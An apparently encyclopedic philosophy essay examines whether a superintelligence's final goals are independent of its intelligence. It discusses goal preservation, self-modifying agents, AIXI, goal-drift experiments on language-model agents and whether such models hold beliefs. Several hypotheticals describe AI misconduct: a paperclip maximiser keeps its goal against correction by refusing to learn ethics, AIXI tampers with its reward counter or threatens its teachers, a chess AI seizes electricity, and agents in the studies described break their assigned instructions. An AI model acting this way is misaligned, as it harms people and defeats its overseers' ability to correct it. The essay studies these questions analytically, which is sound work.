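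Other changes would be less pleasant. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly hate getting less than $80 will probably get $80, unless it meets another like itself. A paperclip maximiser that expects enemies might come to detest green paperclips. Its enemies would then make them to spite it, which would serve its old goal.

An agent also won't always want to become honest. Suppose it must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if they can't tell which it is. An agent known never to lie would announce a strong castle, so its silence would reveal a weak one. If the agent loses 100 when attackers destroy the castle and 20 when they raid the fields, the honest agent loses 50 on average, while an agent known to be capable of lying loses 20.

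Miller and colleagues say that most such changes happen only if the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly see. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to change, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. But if many equally matched machines competed so fiercely that any slight disadvantage was fatal, each would have to give nearly all the weight in its goal to influencing the others, and they might all end up with almost the same goal.

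In an example from Häggström, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The maximiser calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

These examples show that final goals needn't last, but none of them involves the machine discovering a moral truth. If the more powerful AI had wanted thumbtacks, the same reasoning would have produced a thumbtack maximiser.

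### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal-content integrity is supposed to rely only on means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal it abandoned.

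In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing at anything she wants to do.

The obvious reply is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday, while she still had the goal. A critic in the discussion of Southan's online post, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, makes this reply using a simplified version of another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that keeping the goal is a necessary means to that.

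Southan and his co-authors agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to give up a means it will need. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal by the time it would fail at it.

This argument seems to prove too much. If a mother wants her children to be provided for after her death but doesn't buy life insurance, they may end up poor. She won't have the goal by then, because she will be dead, yet not buying the insurance looks like a clear failure to take the means to her end. She wants her children to be all right whether or not she is there to want it. Similarly, a machine may want there to be paperclips in a thousand years, and not just want to succeed at whatever it is trying to do then.

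Some of the disagreement is about what a goal is. One commenter argues that an agent can have a goal in the way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, so that it would also refuse to become someone who murders. Southan accepts that some agents might have goals like this, but says that the general argument for goal preservation is meant to cover every rational agent, including ones very unlike humans. He also says that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational. He claims that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, but doesn't predict that a superintelligence would do so.

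If he is right, a superintelligence could drop its paperclip goal without making an instrumental mistake. That would remove one obstacle to the objection, but an objector would still need a reason to think every superintelligence would drop the goal, since keeping it would be just as rational.

### A theorem about agents that can rewrite themselves

A commenter on Southan's post compares his argument with a mathematical result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, 2016). The paper studies agents that can rewrite their own utility function, the formula that rates how good each outcome is. What an agent does with this ability depends on how it evaluates the future.

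| Agent | How it evaluates the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | Rewrites itself to be satisfied with anything |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, without foreseeing that a changed self would act differently | May change its goal by accident |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing how a changed self would act | Makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal by the original function |

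A realistic paperclip maximiser will refuse to become a thumbtack maximiser, because it foresees that its future self would make thumbtacks and it values only paperclips. Southan says his own argument isn't about hedonistic agents and doesn't assume that an agent evaluates the future in either of the ways that lead to self-modification.

The proof for realistic agents assumes that they can work out the best course of action and that the world responds to what an agent does, not to which utility function it has. The second assumption excludes the agents in Miller and colleagues' examples, whose neighbours treat them differently after inspecting their goals. The theorem shows that if an agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees the effects of changing itself, it won't choose changes that work against that goal. It doesn't show that every intelligent agent is realistic in this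 sense.

Real machines will make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee fails for imperfectly rational agents, whose performance can deteriorate exponentially as they modify themselves. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, argues without a theorem that no agent has a perfect model of reality, because such a model would have to be as complex as reality. A machine might therefore change its goal by accident, even if it never did anything that it believed would change it.

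### Changes that the agent doesn't choose

Goal-content integrity is an argument about choices, but people don't normally choose their beliefs. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain doesn't first consider whether believing it's raining would serve her goals. If a machine acquires a moral belief in the same way, and that belief changes its goal, it has no chance to compare the old goal with the new one before the change. Suppose it comes to see that killing is wrong while reading court records to learn how judges will treat its factories. It would have the new motive before it could work out how many fewer paperclips it would make.

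Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child. They may not particularly value the future child when they decide, or even like children, but may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Someone who didn't want to change in this way could decide not to have the child. Similarly, a machine trying to keep its goal has to act before it acquires a belief that would change that goal.

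### Refusing to learn

Suppose a machine expects to make 100 paperclips if it never studies ethics. Studying would help it predict people, and if its goal survived, it would make 120. But it thinks there is an even chance that what it learned would change its goal, in which case it would make only 5. If it studies, it can expect

0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 5 = 62.5 paperclips.

This is less than 100, so it doesn't study. It would study only if the chance of a changed goal were below about 17% (20/115).

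In standard models of decision-making, information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. But here studying ethics has a value of 62.5 − 100 = −37.5 paperclips. The standard models assume that the agent will still pursue the same goal after learning something, and this machine may not. Bostrom mentions other reasons to prefer ignorance, such as the effort of learning, or having a final goal that involves not knowing something. He points to the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

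The machine gives up the chance of 20 extra paperclips, but it isn't planning badly, since refusing to study is its best plan. It would still be less capable than a machine that could study ethics safely, and how much less depends on what else it has to avoid. If it could stay ignorant of ethics only by also ignoring psychology and history, it might expect to make only 50 paperclips without studying. It would then do better to study and take the risk. If Railton's hypothesis that intelligence and ethical responsiveness have a common root held for machines, the machine would lose a great deal by staying ignorant.

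The machine might also get the benefits of studying people without the danger by having a separate system study them and report only predictions, such as that the miners will strike on Friday.

An objector can reply that a machine clever enough to see that a new belief could change its goal may already have learned too much. If it knows exactly which moral truth would change its goal, it already knows the thing it is trying not to learn. But the machine could avoid the belief without knowing what it is, just as a woman who has seen two friends join a cult can stay away from its meetings without having heard any of the arguments. The harder problem is that a young machine may not have had any such warning, and might come across the belief while it was still too naive to avoid it.

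### Müller and Cannon's argument

A machine that refused to think about ethics would hardly be superintelligent in the broad sense of outperforming people in almost every field. Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI mixes up two senses of "intelligence". Bostrom's thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which they accept can go with any goal. General intelligence, which humans have, includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, so that they both enjoy the game.

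Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think an AI would need something like the general's ability before it could escape human control. A chess program that knows only the board is no threat to humanity. It becomes a threat if it realises that it could play better by seizing the electricity supply, and to realise this it has to consider more than the board.

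Once it can do that, they ask, why should it stop before wondering whether chess matters? Their superintelligent Go player can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but supposedly can't reach the thought that some things are more important than winning. They find this line arbitrary. They consider four ways in which a machine's reflection might fail to change its behaviour:

1. It is unable to reflect on its goals.
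2. It is able to, but wouldn't.
3. It would reflect on its goals, but never revise them.
4. It would revise its goals, but still not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon say that all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. The fact that people do this is good evidence that intelligent agents can, but weaker evidence that every possible superintelligence would.

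Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since people can. But he rejects the suggestion that it would revise its goals without acting on them, because he takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would think about its final goals. People seem to think about theirs more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but this may depend on its design.

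His main reply is that a superintelligence would rarely or never revise its final goals, except in special cases like the one with the heap of paperclips. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, a machine needs a standard for comparing goals, and while it is deciding, that standard is still the number of paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't use a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was defending. The answer also makes it true by definition that nobody ever gives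 up a final goal after deciding that it isn't worthwhile. If a monk loses his faith and becomes a banker, one could say his real goal all along was to pray until he found something better, but there is no reason to believe it.

Häggström also points out that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider whether a claim is true, or in the sense that it can conclude that the claim is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether some things matter more than Go. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from concluding that it is. Whether its intelligence would lead it to conclude that some things matter more than Go depends on whether that claim is true, which in turn depends on whether there are truths about what matters that hold regardless of the agent's goals.

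Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon is similar. He argues that a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips would probably be able to reconsider that goal, but might have no motive to change it, since changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips. He suggests that people are different because a machine's training may fix its final goals independently of its reasoning.

Both replies assume that only the machine's existing goals can give it a motive to change. Anyone who thinks beliefs can motivate by themselves will deny this. If concluding that paperclips don't matter gave the machine a new motive, it would no longer be judging by paperclips alone. Müller and Cannon's argument therefore still depends on whether moral beliefs can motivate every mind, which was disputed earlier. They recognise this when they discuss a machine that sees that its goals are wrong but has no motive to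 act otherwise. They ask whether such moral insight is possible, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But a machine without *moral* motivation could still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

They also consider the possibility that reflection can't find fault with a goal because every goal is as good as any other. They think that people who warn of existential risk would then have to say that extinction is bad only according to their own ethics, and couldn't discuss this with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is very sceptical of moral realism but says he discusses ethical positions almost daily.

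Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture an agent's changing goal as a path that runs through the space of possible goals and may eventually settle somewhere. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if moral truth compels every intelligent agent. An intermediate possibility is that there are a limited number of stable goals, each attracting agents that start near it. Most goals would then be impossible to keep, but a machine's starting point would still matter, and the stable goals need not all be good.

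### What a goal comes to mean

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) also rejects the view that a rational machine can't change its final goal. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it finds its own way to a destination someone else has chosen. Totschnig is interested in a stronger kind, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. He argues that an AI's final goal could well change as it came to understand itself and its surroundings better. He means that this is possible in principle, so his conclusion allows that another AI might keep its goal forever.

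According to Dennis, Totschnig thinks that a machine's values would guide such changes, and that people might have no control over those values. Dennis doubts that a machine needs to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. A machine with the fixed final goal of serving humanity might make paperclips until there were enough and then move on to something else. Most people would probably call that machine autonomous.

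A machine might also keep its goal in name but change its mind about what the goal means. Dennis describes an argument by Petersen, which Totschnig takes up, that a superintelligence would have to consider what paperclips are for. If it turned all the world's paper into bent wire, the wire might not count as paperclips, because there would be no paper left to clip. A machine that reached this conclusion might leave some paper, and perhaps some people to use it. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine too rigid to rethink what a paperclip is, but she isn't convinced that such a machine is impossible. A designer could also define the goal by the wire's size, shape and material, without mentioning paper.

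A discovery in physics could cause more trouble. Suppose a machine's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible exist in the galaxy at the same moment. It then learns from the theory of relativity that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. The goal was defined as if there were a single answer, so although it hasn't changed, it no longer determines which of two plans is better.

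An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal stated in the old terms may be undefined in the new ones. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He proposes matching each state in the new model with a mixture of states in the old model that behaves as similarly as possible, then valuing the new state at the average value of that mixture. Bostrom says in a footnote that an agent might change how it represents its goal in order to carry the goal over into a new ontology.

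Goal-content integrity doesn't determine which translation of its old goal the machine will choose when the old goal favors neither. For example, the machine might count the paperclips that exist at one time by the clocks on Earth, or by those on a fast-moving spaceship. A moral motive too weak to override the goal might lead it to pick the translation that required fewer deaths. But it could equally pick the one that was easier to calculate, and either way it would go on making paperclips.

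### Goal drift in today's AI agents

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI agents stick to a goal over a long task. They gave language models a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them to pursue a competing one. Every model drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text, which is very different from reconsidering a goal and finding it unworthy.

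*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models and found that most kept their goals under direct pressure. But many drifted when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Without such a record, the newer models kept their goals better than the older ones had, which fits the idea that more capable agents have more stable goals, though developers also train these models to follow instructions.

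*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) comes closer to the motivating belief objection. It gave coding agents, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, instructions that conflicted with values such as privacy and security, and tested whether the agents would break them during a task. The agents were more likely to break an instruction when it went against a value they held strongly than when it supported one. An instruction at the start of a task is more like an employee's orders than a final goal, though an objector might see the result as a small example of a moral consideration defeating an assigned goal. If these agents have final goals at all, the values that led them to disobey are better candidates than the instructions, and those values came from their training.

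## Agents designed without room for a motivating belief

Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis try to avoid the dispute about moral beliefs by describing a highly intelligent agent whose design gives moral beliefs no way to affect what it wants. If such an agent is possible, the objection fails for that agent, however human motivation works.

### How AIXI works

The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. As Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, it acts, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward.

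AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. It learns by discarding programs that don't match what has happened so far. It then chooses the act that leads to the highest expected total reward. In simplified form, the score of a plan is the sum, over all the remaining programs *q*, of

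2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × (total future reward if *q* is correct).

The full formula also allows for AIXI choosing its later acts in the light of what it observes in the meantime.

Suppose AIXI runs a paperclip factory, and a counter at the gate sends it one point of reward per tonne. Only two programs still match its experience, one of 10 bits and one of 12 (real ones would be vastly longer). The shorter program gets four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely. Dismantling the nearby town for its steel will bring 100 points if the shorter program is correct, but none if the longer one is, because the army will destroy the factory first. Leaving the town alone brings 30 points either way. The expected reward for dismantling the town is 0.8 × 100 = 80 points, so AIXI dismantles it. But if it first sees soldiers on the road, which the shorter program doesn't predict, it discards that program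 and leaves the town alone.

AIXI might also read a flawless proof that killing is wrong. It would discard every program that couldn't have produced those words, and it might conclude that people who had read the proof would fight harder for the town. But each program only generates observations and rewards, so AIXI can't distinguish two hypotheses that differ only about whether killing is wrong. AIXI is also defined to maximise only the sum of the rewards, so no discovery can add a term for the wrongness of killing to its formula.

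According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI doesn't know at first what will earn reward and has to learn this from experience. If its teachers began to reward kindness, it would learn to be kind. It might also try to influence them, and Hutter raises the possibility that it would threaten a teacher to get more reward. He thinks AIXI would probably kill itself if its teachers had raised it to believe in a heaven where it would get maximal reward forever. In all these cases, a belief changes what AIXI does only by changing how much reward it expects.

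The AIXI in the factory wants high readings from the counter, so it isn't strictly a paperclip maximiser. It would tamper with the counter if it could do so without being stopped. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a general class of utility functions, which can rate an agent's whole history of actions and observations and so allow many more goals. But that history contains only what the agent has done and perceived, so a machine that valued paperclips in this way might be satisfied with a convincing film of them.

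### From an ideal agent to a physical one

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent among those that maximise a reward signal. This is true only on average. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent gets a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones, but other agents can do better in particular environments. The result also depends on how one measures simplicity. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad choice of starting weights can make AIXI stick to a fixed way of acting that isn't the best, as long as it works tolerably well. Giving AIXI a moral belief wouldn't correct this.

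The more serious problem is that no computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Armstrong therefore imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources, that has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve the super-agent's goals. The super-agent would design the most effective AI that meets those conditions. The super-agent doesn't have to be possible, because the argument only requires that the AI it designs could exist.

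But this thought experiment doesn't show how intelligent the best design would be. An all-knowing engineer could design the fastest possible horse-drawn carriage, but it wouldn't outrun an express train. Similarly, if every physical machine above some level of intelligence had to have moral beliefs that ruled out putting paperclips above everything else, the super-agent's best paperclip maximiser would be below that level.

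Armstrong replies by spelling out what this would mean. Anyone who denies his restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, has to claim that there is some goal G for which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
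3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and vast knowledge of AI.
4. A human society with great resources that was highly motivated to achieve G couldn't do so.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

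Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", though he says the later ones follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. The fourth is probably the hardest to believe. Human societies have pursued terrible goals with great skill, and it would be surprising if a rich country determined to make as many paperclips as possible couldn't do it.

An objector can answer that the people in that country might want paperclips only as a means to something else, such as money or safety. Armstrong's informal definition of a goal allows this, because it requires only that an agent reach similar outcomes from very different starting points. The motivating belief objection is about what an agent wants for its own sake, so the objector can accept that a society could make paperclips very efficiently and still deny that a superintelligence could have paperclips as its final goal.

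Armstrong's argument from oracles is harder to answer. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world, including what would happen if they made a certain decision. If someone connected an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, that AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for achieving G. Together they would be a superintelligence with goal G. If the goal were to make paperclips, a few lines of code might even be enough to compare the oracle's forecasts and choose an option.

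The objector could say that the oracle would have its own moral beliefs and would refuse to help. But then any machine good enough at forecasting would have to care how others used its forecasts. The objector could also deny that the oracle and the simpler AI form a single agent with a single goal, but if the two dismantled the town together, its residents would be harmed either way.

Armstrong defends a weaker claim about the machines people could build, that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on their goals. He sets the literature on moral realism aside as too contentious. In a note to an earlier draft, he says the paper succeeds if it forces people who believe a smart enough AI will work out the right morality to give positive arguments for that belief. A good argument that moral beliefs motivate every mind would meet this challenge, and his list doesn't rule one out.

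### Whether AIXI begs the question

A moral realist might object that using AIXI as a counterexample assumes what it is supposed to prove. On this view, if AIXI can't understand that killing is wrong, it is missing an important part of reality and shouldn't be called superintelligent.

The mathematics of AIXI involves no assumptions about ethics, so a realist can accept every theorem about it. The realist objects to calling AIXI "intelligent". But AIXI is extremely intelligent in Bostrom's narrow sense, and a realist who wants the word to include moral insight isn't arguing against his thesis.

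The realist has a better reply about physical machines. AIXI can manage without moral understanding because it considers every possible program. A physical machine couldn't do this, so it would need shortcuts, and according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* these have to come from values. If those values had to be moral ones, AIXI would be a poor guide to which machines can exist.

There is a little evidence on the other side. Hutter describes a program that approximates AIXI on an ordinary computer and that learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. These examples show that some planning skill doesn't require moral understanding, but playing games is very different from running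 an economy.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that engineers could build more capable machines by training a huge model to predict text and then adding planning. The trained model could be a rough version of the part of AIXI that predicts. They say the arguments for this approach are neither complete nor conclusive. If it worked, the objector would have to explain why improving the predictor and the planner would at some point give the machine a new motive.

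Sekatskaya argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. An agent like AIXI would not count as a genuine moral agent, so her view is compatible with a superintelligence that has no concern for morality. The motivating belief objection requires that every superintelligence be a moral agent, which her argument does not.

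### An optimiser without beliefs

AIXI has something like beliefs, since its weights represent how likely it takes each program to be. Bostrom also suggests that a highly intelligent system, or "optimization process", could be too alien to have any clear counterpart of human beliefs and desires. If such a system has no beliefs, it has no motivating beliefs, an argument Danaher named the "No-Belief Defence".

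Bostrom says little in support of this, adding only that it would be the case if someone could build such a system to be motivated to pursue any given final goal. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher complains that this does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis. He is right, because anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could have any goal whatever will also doubt that someone could build such a system.

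The defence needs an independent example. Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and antibiotic-resistant bacteria without having any beliefs, but it can't plan ahead. Armstrong notes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave the same way. The missile shows that something can hit a target without moral beliefs, but it doesn't settle the question about the smarter bomb.

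Danaher's version of the objection also covers "functional analogues" of beliefs, meaning states that do the same job. A system that is good at achieving many different goals probably has such states. Richens and colleagues proved, for agents in a simple kind of world, that an observer could work out how the world behaves from a competent agent's choices. A powerful optimiser might store this information in a form that nobody would recognise as a belief, but it is hard to see how it could do without the information.

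It is also unclear how something with no counterpart of desire could have a final goal. Bostrom must think this is possible, since he describes the alien system as motivated. *Meta-ethics and AI* suggests something similar. It separates moral intention from moral motivation and holds that an AI could intend to act morally without any of the feelings or desires that push people to do so. If that is right, a machine could presumably also intend to make paperclips without any desire to.

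### Training a machine for almost any reward

Dung starts from existing machines instead of ideal ones. He argues that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic has to show that a system can't have, or can't learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way, since engineers can use it to make a system excellent at earning almost any reward.

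Dung mentions one exception, which is when the reward is too rare. Suppose engineers put an untrained robot in an iron mine and reward it only when it produces a paperclip. It may dig at random for centuries without producing one, and so never learn anything. The engineers could also reward it for finding ore and making wire, but then they would no longer be rewarding only paperclips.

Some rewards may also be too narrow to produce a superintelligence, a possibility that Dung leaves open. A system rewarded only for its score in a video game may become brilliant at the game, but it won't learn chemistry. General intelligence may therefore require varied tasks, but rewards broad enough to produce it need not be moral. A company could reward a machine for its profits in a thousand industries, and the machine might learn chemistry, law and psychology as a result.

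The argument may not cover other methods of training. Dung mentions one in which engineers don't specify the reward in advance, and the machine works out what people want from their behaviour. Some philosophers deny that a system that has only learned to imitate correct answers can have goals.

### Whether a trained machine wants its reward

Dung uses a thin notion of a goal, in which attributing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. He thinks the reward function seems to determine a system's final goal in this sense. This is certainly true of AIXI, which is defined to maximise reward. But when a neural network is trained, the reward is only a signal for adjusting the network, which needn't represent the reward anywhere.

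For example, engineers might reward a robot for collecting boxes of paperclips in a warehouse where every such box is red. The robot could learn to want paperclips, red boxes, or the approval of the person who watches it. All three goals would earn the same reward during training. The engineers would find out which one it had learned only when conditions changed, perhaps when someone delivered a red box of thumbtacks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says there is "no doubt" that goals may generalise wrongly to some degree in new environments, and adds that engineers may find this hard to detect.

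This weakens Dung's argument somewhat. Engineers who can train a system to earn almost any reward can't necessarily give it almost any final goal. A machine trained to make paperclips might end up wanting to please the factory's owners, and never harm anyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also reports an argument that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. But the difference between reward and goal doesn't favour good goals in particular, since a machine rewarded for kindness might learn only to look kind.

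AIXI also differs from a trained network in that its formula keeps what it learns separate from what it maximises. Training a network adjusts the same numbers to improve both its knowledge and its behaviour, so something the network learns about the world could change what it pursues. AIXI is therefore good evidence that an agent closed to moral beliefs is conceivable, but weak evidence that the machines people are now building are closed to them.

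### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or desires. If the models have neither, they could be the example that the no-belief defence lacks, because they are already good at many tasks.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. In one experiment they describe, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the model played just as well in games that began with the one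 the researchers had left out of its training.

A system can represent a board without having beliefs about it, since beliefs also have to guide action. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether anything in a model guides its decisions as a belief would. They used 500 cases from each of three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others calling for a decision or offering a bet. If the model has a degree of belief about the case, a single number should predict all 16 answers.

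This largely held for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from some answers and used it to predict the others. Their predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method worked much less well for weaker models, whose choices also changed more when a decision was presented as a bet. Two copies of the same model could form different beliefs about a case if they had reasoned about it differently. All these beliefs were about matters of fact, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that these are beliefs.

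The evidence about desires is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents can break a large task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails, which looks like wanting to finish the job. But the user sets the goal, and the agents typically remember nothing from one session to the next. Their training, background instructions and the user's request may also conflict. Their apparent goals may therefore not form a coherent set of desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether these agents have desires at all.

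*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that on many theories of belief and desire, agents built around language models can have both, though a theory that ties these states closely to how human minds work may not allow it. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, denies that ChatGPT-4o has the kind of beliefs and desires that humans have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. If they are right, a model that writes "killing is wrong" isn't expressing a moral judgement.

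If the strongest sceptics are right, the motivating belief objection doesn't apply to these systems. A much more capable system of the same kind could then plausibly lack beliefs too, which would give Bostrom his example. Currie's claim wouldn't be enough to show this, because a machine could lack human beliefs and still have the functional analogues that Danaher mentions.

Another possibility is that models have beliefs but no desires. On the Humean theory, their beliefs then couldn't motivate them. A model that acted on a moral belief alone would be a counterexample to the theory, but it would be hard to rule out that the model's training or instructions had supplied the motive.

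If models have both beliefs and desires, the objection applies to them, and it matters what counts as having a moral belief. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss interpretationism, on which a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour. An interpretationist might say that a machine believes killing is wrong only if that belief helps explain what it does as well as what it says. The belief would then come with a motive, as the objector wants. But Dung's reply to internalism applies here too, because a machine that condemned killing and dismantled the town anyway might not count as having the belief.

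## Which goals would be ruled out, and how far that would reassure

Even if all four links of the motivating belief objection held, they wouldn't show which goals it rules out. Danaher notes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* that whether the objection would make superintelligence less dangerous "depends, of course, on what the moral truth really is".

### What different moralities would forbid

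Which goals are forbidden, allowed or required varies a great deal from one moral theory to another.

According to hedonistic utilitarianism, the right act is the available one that produces the most pleasure minus suffering. This rules out nearly every goal, including harmless ones. A machine that only wanted to prove theorems would be wrong to use a computer for that if the same computer could be running pleasant experiences. Some freedom might remain where two plans are equally good. Häggström points out that the true morality could allow tiebreakers, in which case different machines could settle on different goals.

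A rights-based morality mostly limits how an agent may pursue its goals. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and Armstrong mentions his work as one basis for expecting intelligent machines to behave well. A machine could accept Gewirth's argument and still have the goal of making paperclips, as long as it made them without violating anyone's rights. A completely permissive morality would forbid nothing, though Danaher thinks such a morality is unlikely to be true.

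| If the true morality is | Paperclips by any means | Paperclips without violating rights | As much pleasure as possible, by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Rights-based | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Completely permissive | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Even utilitarianism would not rule out making paperclips in every case. *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, imagines a superintelligence that feels genuine happiness when it makes paperclips. If its happiness outweighed everything people stood to lose, a utilitarian would have to side with the superintelligence.

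Danaher says in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* that refuting the orthogonality thesis might not affect Bostrom's wider case for worrying, because even a machine with a benign final goal could choose harmful means. A rights-based morality would also address this problem if it always motivated the machine strongly enough, since a machine that believes killing is wrong has a reason not to kill as a means to its goal. Utilitarianism would not, because it allows any means that leads to the best result.

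A morality that only forbids harm has its own problems. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed that a machine's moral code should rule out harmful goals without suggesting any goals or requiring the machine to help anyone. Another replied that a machine with perfect foresight might find that everything it could do, including nothing, would eventually harm somebody. It would then have to weigh harms and benefits, much as a utilitarian does. The first participant answered that doing nothing is always permissible, because the machine doesn't cause the harm that follows. On that view, a superintelligence that could easily deflect an asteroid would do no wrong by letting it hit the Earth.

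### If nothing matters

Danaher suggests that greater intelligence might lead to nihilism. Superintelligences' friendliness to people might be guaranteed if they all came to share certain moral beliefs, but he says "all bets are off" if they all became nihilists.

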